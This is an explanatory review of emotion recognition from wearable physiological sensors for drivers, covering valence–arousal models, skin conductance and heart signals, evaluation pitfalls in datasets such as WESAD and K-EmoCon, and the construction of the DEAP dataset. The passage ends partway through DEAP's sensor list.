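# Recognising drivers' emotions from wearable physiological sensors: accuracy, the DEAP dataset and privacy

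## Arousal, valence and the idea of a car that senses mood

Affect recognition means automatically estimating a person's emotional state from measurements of the body, face, voice or behaviour. Researchers pursue it for health care, teaching, entertainment and cars. In a car, the aim is to estimate how the driver feels during a journey. A typical experimental system records signals such as heartbeat or skin conductance, which is how easily the skin carries a small electric current and rises with sweating. The system then makes one estimate for each short stretch of recording, called a window. Many systems estimate both arousal, which is how activated a person feels, from calm to excited, and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is.

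### The two-dimensional model

Valence and arousal come from the circumplex model of affect, which the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. Russell arranged feelings around a circle on a plane, with valence on the horizontal axis, arousal on the vertical axis and a neutral state at the centre. *DRER* (Oh, Ryu and colleagues, 2021), a driving-simulator study with co-authors from Hyundai Motor Group, placed eight states that matter to drivers on this plane, including anger, fear, boredom and relief. Contentment falls in the same quarter as relief, according to *The Confrustion Constellation* (2025), a paper on how confusion and frustration relate.

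| State | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | negative | high |
| Fear | negative | high |
| Excitement | positive | high |
| Boredom | negative | low |
| Relief | positive | low |
| Contentment | positive | low |

Arousal alone cannot identify an emotion. A driver with high arousal may be furious with a lorry that has just pulled out, or delighted by a goal on the radio. Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference*, use anger and excitement to show why the second axis is necessary, because both states are high in arousal and only valence separates them. This matters particularly for wearable sensors, since skin conductance follows arousal closely but carries little information about valence.

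Valence and arousal do not always distinguish one emotion from another. Anger and fear have the same signs in the table, although an angry driver and a frightened one may do opposite things with the accelerator. How much the two dimensions leave out depends on what they are used to explain. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), a study of emotion labels and faces, found that they accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the emotions people reported, but only 13% of the variation in the output of a classifier that worked from measured patterns in the face. The model may therefore describe what people say about their feelings better than it describes their facial expressions.

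### Emotion, stress, workload and fatigue

Driving studies often measure one state but describe it as another, so it helps to distinguish emotion, mood and stress. An emotion is a brief reaction to something that has happened. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) summarises functionalist theories on which it lasts for seconds. A mood, such as irritability or cheerfulness, lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. Stress is the strain of facing demands that seem hard to meet. It can accompany anger or fear, but it can also occur without them, for example on a difficult stretch of road.

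Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. A driver negotiating a busy junction may have a high workload without any strong feeling, though rising workload usually brings some stress. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, also distinguish fatigue from drowsiness, which they say are confused even in the scientific literature. A driver can have either without the other. Fatigue is tiredness after long physical or mental effort, and a break relieves it. Drowsiness is the state between waking and sleep, and sleep relieves it.

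These states are hard to tell apart because heart rate, skin conductance and heart rate variability (the variation in time between successive heartbeats) all respond to workload and drowsiness as well as to emotion. Halin and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes suddenly to avoid an accident. The driver's heart rate changes sharply, but the change has no direct link with sleepiness, so a system that relied on heart rate to estimate drowsiness would get it wrong. The same event would mislead a system designed to detect anger.

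Some of the confusion arises earlier, when researchers name what they have measured. Oh and colleagues describe an earlier camera system for detecting stressed drivers whose designers counted anger and disgust as stress. A high score would show that the system recognised those two facial expressions, but not that it could detect a driver who was struggling with heavy traffic and keeping a straight face.

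### How people rate their own feelings

Researchers cannot observe a feeling directly, so they usually ask people to rate their own. The common tool is the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of simple cartoon figures that range from frowning to smiling for valence and from sleepy to visibly agitated for arousal. In the nine-point version, a person rates each scale from 1 to 9 by marking one of five figures or one of the four gaps between them. Someone who has just watched a frightening clip might mark 2 for valence and 8 for arousal. DEAP, a widely used set of recordings from people watching music videos, also has ratings from 1 to 9.

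A single rating for a whole clip doesn't show how feelings change within it. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025), in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, used recordings in which people moved a joystick over a nine-point grid as they watched, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. The apparatus logged the joystick's position 20 times a second. Drivers can't easily give such detailed ratings because they need both hands and most of their attention for the road.

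The alternative to self-rating is to have observers judge the person's state, usually from video. Of the 25 datasets that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 13 relied on observers and another six combined observers with self-ratings. Observers are more consistent with one another, but they have limited insight into what a person feels. People who rate themselves have that insight, but they may exaggerate, understate or misremember their feelings, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. Either way, a system's accuracy is measured against human judgements that contain errors.

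### Why put this in a car, and with what sensors

The usual argument for sensing a driver's mood is safety. Anger, stress and distraction can all impair driving, and a car that detected them might warn the driver or adjust its own behaviour. Halin and colleagues cite an analysis of American crashes from 2005 to 2007 that attributed the critical reason to the driver in 94% of cases. That figure covers all driver errors and gives no share for anger or stress, so it supports monitoring drivers in general far more than estimating their emotions. Research has also focused mostly on other driver states, and 44 of the 56 earlier reviews that Halin and colleagues examined dealt with drowsiness.

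The other motive is comfort. Oh and colleagues imagine a car that responds to the driver's emotional state by selecting a driving mode, playing a song to change the atmosphere or taking over the driving.

Cameras and microphones can monitor a driver's state without touching the body, and European Union safety rules have helped to bring driver-facing cameras into new cars. But a driver may frown because they are unhappy or because the sun is in their eyes, and an algorithm cannot reliably distinguish between the two from the image alone. Poor lighting and covered faces cause further errors.

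The second route uses vehicle data on speed, braking, steering and lane position, much of which already travels over the car's internal network. These data become less useful as the car takes over more of the driving. For instance, when adaptive cruise control sets the speed, the speed no longer reflects anything about the driver.

The third route is to measure the body, with a watch or other wearable, or with sensors in the steering wheel, seat or belt. Drivers cannot easily fake these signals, but they are awkward to record. Electrodes in a steering wheel can pick up the heartbeat only while both hands touch separate conducting parts of it, and road vibration disturbs the seat and belt sensors that detect a heartbeat through small movements. Oh and colleagues chose skin conductance for their simulator partly because it can be measured at the palm or wrist, whereas heart signals usually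 required electrodes on the chest.

### How researchers score a system

Most affect recognition systems are statistical models with many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs match a set of known answers, called labels, as closely as possible. If a driver rated one minute of a journey 7 for arousal, the skin conductance recorded in that minute is the input and 7 is the label. In testing, researchers run the trained model on recordings they kept out of training and compare its outputs with the labels. For example, they might train it on journeys from Monday to Thursday and test it on Friday's.

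An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. If 70 of 100 test windows are labelled "calm" and 30 are labelled "angry", a program that ignores every sensor and always answers "calm" is right 70% of the time. This is the majority baseline, and a model with 72% accuracy on the same windows beats it by only two percentage points.

Accuracy also depends on whose recordings are used for training and testing. In a leave-one-subject-out test with 30 drivers, researchers train the model on 29, test it on the remaining one, repeat this until each driver has been left out once, and average the results. The score estimates how well the system would work for a stranger, such as the buyer of a new car. If segments of the same driver's recordings appear in both training and testing, the model can use that driver's individual patterns of heartbeat and sweating, and the score then measures the easier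 task of recognising emotions in someone whose data the model has already seen.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two angry windows score 0.9 and 0.4, and two calm windows score 0.6 and 0.2, the angry window scores higher in three of the four possible angry-calm pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model that always answers "calm" has an AUROC of 0.5 however common calm is, while its accuracy rises with the share of calm windows.

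In a competition organised by Coles and colleagues, how well the teams appeared to do depended on the baseline. Twelve teams received the same recordings of 30 people, including heart activity, skin conductance, breathing, skin temperature and muscle activity, and tried to predict the joystick ratings of valence and arousal. The organisers tested every team in four ways: on new people, on a kind of emotion absent from training, on a different video meant to produce the same emotion, and on later parts of the same videos. All the teams beat random guessing in every test. But they won only 46% of the time against a program that always predicted the average rating from the training data, which is the equivalent of the majority baseline for numerical ratings.

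Seven of the twelve teams beat the average when tested on new people, but only three did when tested on a new video. On new people, those seven reduced the combined error on two nine-point scales by between 0.008 and 0.5 of a point. The data came from seated volunteers with laboratory sensors, a far easier setting than a moving car.

### Do emotions have consistent bodily signatures?

Weak results of this kind may come from poor models or too little data. They may also arise because emotions don't have consistent patterns in the body, a possibility psychologists have debated for about a century. On the classical view, each basic emotion produces its own pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, sweating and other functions without deliberate effort. The pattern is similar enough from one occasion to the next to identify the emotion. On the constructionist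 view, "anger" is a name for varied episodes, and the body's response in each depends on what the person is doing or about to do, such as shouting or freezing, which make different demands on the heart.

The largest test supports the second view. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies. Average heart rate rose by about a third to a half of a standard deviation in anger, fear, happiness and sadness. Brief skin conductance responses grew by a similar amount in those four emotions and in disgust, the fifth emotion examined. They also trained a classifier on the combined pattern of measures to sort cases into the five emotions and a neutral state, and it was right 31.5% of the time. Guessing evenly among the six categories would be right about 17% of the time, but 286 of the 739 effects in the whole collection were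 for anger, so always answering "anger" might have done at least as well as the classifier.

However, that classifier is weaker evidence than it looks. It sorted the average results of studies rather than individuals' recordings, and more than half of the values it needed were missing, so Siegel and colleagues filled them in statistically. Two earlier experiments that used the same films and music are more telling. Researchers found patterns that distinguished emotions among the participants in each experiment, but the two sets of patterns did not match.

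Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed 134 publications and concluded, more favourably, that autonomic responses differ considerably between emotions, provided that the emotions are divided finely enough. For example, heart rate rises in sadness with crying but falls in sadness without it, so a study that pools the two may find no change. Skin conductance rose in most emotions but fell in contentment, relief and some kinds of sadness. The review recorded only whether each measure rose or fell, not by how much, and many of the patterns it reports are based on only a few studies.

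Defenders of distinct patterns also argue that emotions serve different purposes, so the body should prepare differently for each. Their best example is anger and fear, which valence and arousal cannot separate. Kreibig found that blood vessel resistance rises in anger and falls in fear. Siegel and colleagues could not check this difference because only one sample in their collection included this measurement during fear.

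Researchers take that measure with chest electrodes, not a watch. The two reviews agree much more closely on heart rate and skin conductance, the signals a car could collect most easily. Kreibig calls these "convenience measures" and says that relying on them alone has held back the study of bodily responses in emotion.

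## How skin, heart and breathing signals become an emotion estimate

A wristband does not measure arousal or valence directly. It records the conductance of the skin, the light that the skin reflects, its temperature and the movement of the arm. Software then turns these recordings into an estimate, usually in six steps:

1. Sensors record the signals.
2. Software removes or repairs stretches that movement or poor contact has spoiled.
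3. It cuts the recording into windows.
4. It calculates features from each window, which are summary numbers such as the average heart rate.
5. It compares the features with the same person's values at rest.
6. A trained model converts the result into a class, such as "high arousal", or a number on a rating scale.

### What each signal measures

Skin conductance depends on sweat, which is salty and carries current well. The sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls the sweat glands. A sensor passes a tiny current between two electrodes and measures the conductance in microsiemens (µS), typically four times a second on a wristband. The signal has two parts, and both track arousal. The slow level drifts over minutes with general arousal. The brief responses are separate rises on top of it that begin one to three seconds after their trigger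 and fade over several more. In a pilot study described in *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses*, eight people wore a wristband for a week and had between 0 and 24 brief responses a minute.

Heartbeats are commonly timed in two ways. An electrocardiogram (ECG) uses electrodes, usually on the chest, to detect the electrical impulse that sets off each beat. An optical pulse sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which falls slightly as each beat pushes blood through. The vagus nerve, which slows the heart, can change its rate within a beat or two, while the sympathetic nerves, which speed it up, take several seconds. Heart rate mainly tracks arousal, though features from an ECG may carry a little information about valence too.

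Breathing sensors are usually belts that stretch as the chest expands. Adults at rest take roughly 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so a single breath lasts three to five seconds and a reliable rate takes longer to measure. Breathing tends to quicken with arousal, but talking also disrupts it. Breathing also affects the heart, which speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Slow, deep breaths can therefore change heart rate variability without any change in mood.

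Skin temperature reacts more slowly, over tens of seconds. Sympathetic nerves narrow the small blood vessels of the fingers, so less warm blood arrives and the skin cools. Sato (2024), in *Advancements in Sensors and Analyses for Emotion Sensing*, describes an experiment in which fingertip temperature changed with people's arousal ratings as they watched films. Exercise and room temperature also affect skin temperature.

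Facial electromyography uses electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity of contracting muscles. The two most important muscles for emotion are the corrugator supercilii, which draws the eyebrows together in a frown, and the zygomatic major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Both react in a fraction of a second and track valence.

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical activity of large groups of brain cells, which also changes within a fraction of a second. Researchers use it to estimate both valence and arousal, often from signal strength in different frequency bands. Eye and jaw movements produce much larger voltages that can mask the brain's activity. Emotion is also hard to estimate from EEG when a model hasn't been trained on data from that person. In a leave-one-subject-out test, the EEG model in *FC-TFS-CGRU* classified valence correctly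 66% of the time and arousal 59%. DEAP includes EEG, but few drivers would wear a cap of electrodes.

### Cleaning, windows and features

The usual first step in cleaning skin conductance is a filter that removes changes too fast for sweat glands to produce. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, removed everything faster than 0.4 cycles a second, then used a standard algorithm to separate the slowly changing level from the brief responses.

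Movement needs different treatment, because an electrode that shifts on the skin can produce a jump that resembles a real response. To catch such jumps, Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, used a program that flagged a reading if it differed from the average of the last four good ones by at least 0.75 standard deviations and the signal moved back by nearly as much within 1.5 seconds. A real response does not rise and vanish that quickly. The program then removed the jump and one second on either side, and filled the gap with a straight line. This works for short faults, but the team still had to exclude 12 of their 53 participants because one of the two sensors had recorded impossible values.

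The length of the window is a compromise. Alchieri and colleagues used 60 seconds, which is long enough to include slow changes as well as several brief responses. But a five-second flash of anger would fill only a twelfth of that window, and the calm on either side would make it harder to detect. A five-second window would isolate the anger better, but it would contain only about six heartbeats and perhaps no complete skin response.

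From each window, software typically calculates the average slow level of skin conductance, the number of brief responses and their average height. It counts a rise as a response only above some minimum, often 0.01 µS. For the heart, the two most common features are heart rate and RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences between beat intervals. If I₁, I₂ and so on up to Iₙ are the intervals in order, then

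RMSSD = √{[(I₂ − I₁)² + (I₃ − I₂)² + … + (Iₙ − Iₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1)}

Suppose a sensor records four intervals between heartbeats of 800, 780, 810 and 790 milliseconds (ms). Their mean is 795 ms, and 60,000 divided by 795 gives about 75 beats a minute. The successive differences are −20, +30 and −20 ms. Their squares are 400, 900 and 400, which average 567. The square root of that average is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), about 24 ms. A real 60-second window would have about 75 intervals. RMSSD mostly reflects vagus nerve activity and usually falls under stress.

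Small timing errors affect RMSSD far more than average heart rate. If each beat's recorded time has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the errors add about 6σ² to the average squared difference between successive heartbeat intervals, because each difference depends on three beat times and counts the middle one twice. The measured RMSSD is then roughly √(true RMSSD² + 6σ²). With σ at 10 ms, a true RMSSD of 24 ms is measured as about 34 ms, more than 40% too high, while the average heart rate hardly changes.

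Errors of that size are plausible on the wrist. *Immersive virtual reality for reducing public speaking anxiety in students* reports that the EmbracePlus, a research wristband from Empatica, reads the pulse 64 times a second, or about once every 16 ms. Software can estimate when the peak fell between two readings, but the rounded peak of a pulse wave is harder to time than the sharp spike of an ECG.

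### Adjusting to the person and making the estimate

A heart rate of 75 may be normal for one person and high for another. The simplest adjustment is to subtract the person's resting average from each feature and divide by their resting standard deviation, so that 0 means the resting average and +2 means two standard deviations above it. The table applies this to the heart features above and to a count of nine brief skin responses in the same minute. The skin count, resting values and weights are invented for illustration.

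| Feature | This minute | Resting average | Resting standard deviation | Adjusted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 75.5 | 68 | 5 | +1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| RMSSD (ms) | 24 | 40 | 8 | −2.0 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Brief skin responses | 9 | 4 | 2 | +2.5 | 0.8 | +2.0 |

A logistic classifier multiplies each adjusted value by its weight, then adds the results and a constant, here an invented −1.0. The score s is 0.9 + 0.6 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.5. The classifier converts this score into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.92. If the cut-off is 0.5, the output for this minute is "high arousal".

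Suppose a second person has the same readings, but these are also their resting averages. All three adjusted values are then 0, the score is −1.0 and the probability of high arousal falls to 0.27, solely because the baseline is different.

In a real classifier, the weights are set during training. A regression model works similarly but outputs a number instead of a class, such as 6.8 on a nine-point arousal scale. This suits emotion better in principle, because feelings vary by degree and, if the true rating is 7, a guess of 6 can count as a smaller error than a guess of 2.

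Researchers disagree about how to set the baseline. Some standardise each signal over a person's whole session. Siirtola, Tamminen and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emotion with Biosignals*, point out that this is impossible in real time, because the first estimate would need data from the rest of the session. Others record a rest period first, which a car could do only if the driver sat still for a few minutes. Alchieri and colleagues made no adjustment, partly because a person's skin conductance changes over time, which makes an old baseline invalid, and partly because a new user has no baseline.

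### What a wristband loses

The wrist is a convenient place to wear a sensor, but skin conductance is hard to measure well there. The wrist has fewer sweat glands than the palm, as *Assessing Day-to-Day Emotion Dynamics Within the Whole Family* notes, and some of its sweat is for cooling the body. Most wristbands also use dry metal electrodes, which make less reliable contact than the gel electrodes used in laboratories.

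Peeters and colleagues tested how much the device affects the measurements. Their volunteers wore an EmbracePlus, which has dry electrodes, and a research sensor with gel electrodes about a centimetre away on the same wrist. They did breathing exercises and then a Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Finally, they walked along a plank that a virtual reality headset made appear 80 storeys up.

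The two recordings often matched poorly. Among the 41 people with usable data, the average correlation was 0.30, where 1 would mean that the signals rose and fell together perfectly. For seven people, the correlation was negative. The average was still only 0.35 when the researchers used only the part of the session in which everyone sat still, so movement was not the main cause of the mismatch. The wristband's average reading was 0.61 µS, against 2.44 µS for the gel electrodes.

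For each measure, the researchers set in advance the largest difference they would accept between the wristband and gel electrodes. The slow level was within the limit for 44% of people, the total height of the brief responses for 24%, and the number of brief responses for 5%, even with a fairly generous limit of 2.5 responses a minute. A model trained on data from gel electrodes would therefore receive very different numbers from this wristband.

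A device whose readings are wrong can still be useful if they rise at the right moments. On the virtual plank, the gel electrodes and the wristband both recorded clear rises in every measure. In the milder Stroop test, the gel electrodes did so again, but the wristband recorded rises only in the slow level and the average fast-changing part of the signal, not in the number or total height of brief responses. Peeters and colleagues suggest that many real responses were too small on the wristband to pass the 0.01 µS minimum. The moods that matter in driving are probably closer to those in the Stroop test than to fear of falling.

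Both the gel sensor and the wristband were worn on the wrist, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a sensor on the palm. Although the gel sensor served as the reference, its faults ruled out seven participants, while the wristband's ruled out five.

Optical sensors do better on heart rate, at least when people move little. *Assessing Day-to-Day Emotion Dynamics Within the Whole Family* describes heart rate from the older Empatica E4 wristband as comparable to an ECG under those conditions. But in the week-long pilot with eight people, about 20% of the E4's pulse data was unrealistic or spoiled.

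Heart rate variability is hardest to measure when people move. Schreiber, Cinar and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data*, recorded 21 people with a medically certified wrist device as they rested, did mental arithmetic, gave a speech and ran on a treadmill. Less than 5% of the heart rate data was missing, but more than 85% of the beat-interval data was missing during the run. The device also estimated breathing from the wrist, and 40–50% of that data was missing throughout. The researchers dropped both the beat-interval and breathing signals before training any models. RMSSD, which is calculated from beat intervals, is therefore often unavailable from a wrist in motion.

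### Hand-built features, deep networks and pretrained models

Heart rate, RMSSD and response counts are hand-built features, because a researcher decided in advance what to calculate. A deep network takes the signal with little processing and passes it through many layers of adjustable calculations. Training sets the features and the final decision together. The network can find patterns that no one thought to look for, but it needs more data, and it is harder to tell what its estimate depends on.

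Deep networks are now the more common choice. Kosal Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit*, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that deep networks were often more accurate than older methods. They warn that the figures are hard to compare. On DREAMER, a set of heart and brain recordings from 23 people watching film clips, the accuracies they list for arousal range from 68% to 98%, but the studies divided the data and defined the classes differently. Only a few of the 48 studies tested their models on new people, and none ran the final test on a completely separate dataset. The datasets usually omit details such as how well the electrodes touched the skin, so a higher accuracy may come from a better sensor rather than a better model.

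The most direct recent comparison uses WESAD, a 2018 laboratory dataset that has become the standard test for wearable stress detection. Seventeen people wore a chest device and an E4 wristband, and 15 of them had usable data. *Deep Discriminative Feature Fusion of Convolutional and Attention-Based Recurrent Representations* (2026) lists ECG, breathing, muscle activity, temperature and movement among the chest signals, and pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement at the wrist. The participants read neutral magazines for about 20 minutes, spent 10 minutes giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic, and watched funny videos for six and a half minutes. The data are usually labelled by condition (baseline, stress or amusement). With those durations, always answering "baseline" would be right about 55% of the time.

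In *From Stress to Affect*, Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026) trained several models on WESAD and ran leave-one-subject-out tests. Two older methods using simple hand-built features, such as each signal's mean and maximum, were right 60% and 68% of the time, while the best deep network reached 99%. Part of that gap reflects the weak features rather than the merits of deep networks, because the paper's table of earlier results shows that WESAD's creators had reached 80% with a richer set of hand-built features.

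A score of 99% on people outside the training data is suspicious, even compared with 80%. Hagos and colleagues reduced every signal to four readings a second and cut the recordings into 2.5-second windows. Readings 250 ms apart cannot show changes of 20 or 30 ms between heartbeats, so the network could not use heart rate variability in the usual sense. The score varied by only about half a percentage point, while the simplest method's accuracy ranged from 25% for one person to 87% for another. The paper also has two wrist-only accuracies for the same type of network, 91% in one table and 98% in another, with no explanation of the difference.

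### Movement as a shortcut

Movement is one possible explanation, because the participants in WESAD did different things in each condition, and someone giving a speech moves differently from someone reading a magazine. The networks received movement data from accelerometers on the wrist and chest. Siirtola and colleagues left accelerometer data out of their own work on WESAD because a model could learn to recognise the activity instead of the emotion. Hagos and colleagues examined one stress window and found that the network relied more on breathing, heart rate and skin conductance than on wrist movement. But they accept that a single window isn't conclusive, and breathing also changes when a person talks.

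Schreiber and colleagues tested how well models could distinguish rest, mental or social stress, and running. The best accuracy was 66% with physiological signals alone, 79% with movement alone and 77% with both. Movement helps to identify running, so these figures exaggerate its role in recognising emotion, but they show that a model can score well on such data without using heart or skin signals.

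Schreiber and colleagues labelled the arithmetic and speech tasks as stress, but participants' own ratings after every task fell, on average, in the calm and pleasant quarter of the valence–arousal plane. A model could therefore identify the task perfectly and still be wrong about how most people felt.

Scores are much lower when the label is a person's own rating and the model has no movement data. Alchieri and colleagues built UME, a model that uses only skin conductance. They pretrained it, meaning they first trained it without emotion labels, on more than 20,000 hours of E4 recordings from 436 people. A program made two altered copies of each 60-second window, for example by stretching one and adding noise to the other. Training then adjusted the model to give similar outputs for copies of the same window and different outputs for copies of different windows. The resulting features describe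 the signal's general shape, and a simple classifier can use them for a particular task with few labels.

The researchers tested UME on nine other datasets, including WESAD. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Guessing should give about 0.5. The table shows the results for classifying self-rated arousal as high or low in WESAD participants who were not in the classifier's training data.

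| Method | Balanced accuracy for arousal |
|---|---|
| Best of three ways of guessing | 0.58 |
| Simple statistics (mean, spread, minimum, maximum) | 0.61 |
| Hand-built features designed for skin conductance | 0.63 |
| UME without further training | 0.61 |
| UME with further training on WESAD | 0.70 |

Guessing scored above 0.5 here, probably because 15 people with a few ratings each make a small and uneven sample. Pretraining alone did no better than features designed by specialists. Adding further training on the task did better, and the improvement across all the tasks was statistically significant. Even so, balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 0.7. Alchieri and colleagues suspect that this is close to the limit of what skin conductance can reveal about such labels, since very different methods all scored about the same. That seems a fair reading for skin conductance alone, but it leaves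 open how much a good heart signal would add.

### Why valence is harder from the wrist

In the same tests, no method estimated valence significantly better than guessing for people whose data it had not been trained on. UME scored 0.59 and the hand-built features 0.57. When the classifier had been trained on earlier recordings from the same person, UME with further training reached 0.69, so the signal may contain information about valence that varies from person to person.

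Physiology explains much of this. The sympathetic nerves that supply the sweat glands become active when the body prepares for effort, whether the cause is a threat or something pleasant. Heart rate is little better, since it rises on average in happiness as well as in anger and fear. In the worked example above, an excited person and an angry one could both have a heart rate of 75.5, an RMSSD of 24 ms and nine skin responses, and the classifier would have to produce the same estimate for both, however good its weights were.

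Yet Siirtola and colleagues report good results for valence from the WESAD wristband data. They split the signals into 60-second windows, starting a new one every 30 seconds, and used a deep network designed for sequences. They also subtracted each person's baseline rating from their later ratings, so the model had to predict only the change. In leave-one-subject-out tests, R² was 0.71 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

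WESAD's design makes the valence figure less impressive than it looks. Only the stress condition produced strong feelings, and those were unpleasant and high in arousal. Ratings after the funny videos stayed close to baseline. A model could therefore get valence right nearly every time by detecting arousal and labelling it unpleasant.

That assumption fails for one participant, who rated their valence at 7 out of 9 after the stress session, the same as at baseline. They explained that they were cheerful because they were looking forward to the next task. The models failed to predict this rating. Siirtola and colleagues concluded that the rating was unreliable and that the models were probably nearer the truth. I think it is at least as likely that the person was both aroused and cheerful, a combination that was rare in the training data. The average result also doesn't show that valence predictions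 for four of the 15 people had a negative R², which means they were worse than always predicting the mean.

Sensors on the face can help distinguish pleasant from unpleasant feelings because the two tend to activate different muscles. Sato, Murata and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, tested a wearable sensor for the frown and smile muscles. Fifteen people watched films that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant, then watched them again and rated from moment to moment how they had felt the first time. As their ratings became more pleasant, activity fell in the frown muscle and rose in the smile muscle. The wearable sensor did almost as well as a conventional wired one.

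The relation was much weaker in a second experiment, in which people played a bowling video game by swinging their arms. The slopes linking muscle activity to valence shrank from −0.17 and 0.15 to −0.03 and 0.03. They were statistically significant at first, but only marginally so after the researchers removed extreme values. Sato and colleagues suggest that the game caused milder feelings than the films, but it was also closer to daily life. People also frown when they concentrate and smile out of politeness, and few would drive with electrodes on their forehead and cheek.

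### Conversation and memory

Most of these datasets rely on films or set tasks. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (Park, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced one that comes closer to ordinary emotion. For this dataset, 32 people debated in pairs for about 10 minutes whether South Korea should accept refugees from Yemen (*Bidirectional coupling of physiology and emotions reveals unique speaker–listener dynamics*). Each speaker, their partner and five outside observers rated the speaker's arousal and valence for every five seconds of debate.

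Zitouni, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Arousal-Valence Classification from Peripheral Physiological Signals Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, used the 20 participants with the cleanest signals. They took heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature, adjusted each relative to the last 90 seconds of a rest period before the debate, and made one estimate for every five seconds. Their deep network matched the speakers' own ratings 90% of the time for arousal and 92% for valence. A strong older method with hand-built features reached 79% and 85%.

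Those figures are difficult to interpret. The researchers counted ratings of 1 and 2 as low and 3 to 5 as high, so the midpoint counted as high and most windows were high on both dimensions. They don't report how accurate the network would have been if it had always predicted the more common class. For several participants, agreement between the predictions and the ratings was about zero after correcting for chance, as it would be if the network always gave the more common answer for that person. The researchers also divided the data into four parts for testing but don't say whether they kept each person's recordings together. If they did not, the network was tested on people whose recordings were also in its training data.

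Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether the same people appear in both the training and test data. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device*, 45 people recalled events from their own lives that had caused one of four emotions, while an Empatica wristband recorded pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. When the researchers cut each recollection into several segments and allowed segments from the same person into both training and testing, accuracy reached 75%. It was 32% in a leave-one-subject-out test, which uses data from a person excluded from training. Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25% of the time.

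## How the DEAP dataset was made and what it first showed

Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues (2012) created DEAP, which is older than WESAD and K-EmoCon, because they wanted to build a recommender for music videos. The program would infer viewers' emotions from their bodily responses, use them to learn each viewer's taste, and suggest clips to suit the viewer's current mood. The team knew of an earlier dataset of 24 people driving around Boston, but they recorded people watching music videos because they expected a recommender to work better if it was trained on similar material. By the same reasoning, a system for drivers should be trained on data from drivers.

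### Choosing 40 clips from 120

The team began with 120 music videos, 30 for each quarter of the valence–arousal plane. They picked half by hand. For the other half, they drew up 304 emotional keywords and looked for matching tags on Last.fm, a website where listeners label songs with words such as "depressing" or "aggressive". This produced 1,084 songs, from which they chose 60. They rejected songs whose tag repeated a word in the title, and favoured European and North American artists because most participants would be European students.

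A program then looked for the most emotional minute of each video. It estimated arousal (a) and valence (v) from features of the sound and picture, such as loudness, movement and the length of shots. It did this for overlapping one-minute segments, each starting five seconds after the one before, and scored each segment by its distance from neutral:

e = √(a² + v²)

A segment with an arousal of 1.5 and a valence of −2 scores 2.5, so it ranks above a segment with 1 for both, which scores about 1.4. The researchers overrode the program's choice for a few songs with a particularly famous passage.

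Finally, volunteers rated the clips online, with 14 to 16 ratings for each. The team divided each clip's average rating by the standard deviation, which favoured clips with strong and consistent ratings. For example, a clip rated two points above the middle of the scale on average would score 2 if the standard deviation was 1, but only 1 if it was 2. The researchers kept the 10 clips closest to the extreme corner of each quarter. The most extreme pleasant clips were Blur's "Song 2" for high arousal and Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World" for low arousal. The most extreme unpleasant clips were a track by the extreme metal band Napalm Death for high arousal and Sia's "Breathe Me" for low arousal. This selection should have made emotions easier to recognise in DEAP than in a random collection of music videos.

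### Recording the viewers

The participants were 32 healthy people aged 19 to 37, with an average age of 26.9. The team recorded 22 of them in Twente in the Netherlands and 10 in Geneva. Each person sat about a metre from a 17-inch screen, wearing sensors wired to laboratory equipment. Queen Mary University of London's *Dataset Summary* gives the position of each sensor.

| Place | Sensor | Signal |
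|---|---|---|
| Scalp | 32 electrodes | EEG |
| Around the eyes | 4 electrodes | Eye movements and blinks |
| Beside the mouth | 2 electrodes | Activity of the smile muscle |
| Left shoulder | 2 electrodes | Activity of the trapezius, a muscle of the neck and shoulder |
| Left thumb | Pulse sensor | Heartbeat |
| Two fingers of the left hand | 2 electrodes | Skin conductance |
| Left little finger | Thermometer | Skin temperature |
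| Chest | Stretch belt | Breathing |

Koelstra and colleagues also list an ECG among the signals, but the published files have no ECG channel. The heart features in their analysis came from the pulse at the thumb.

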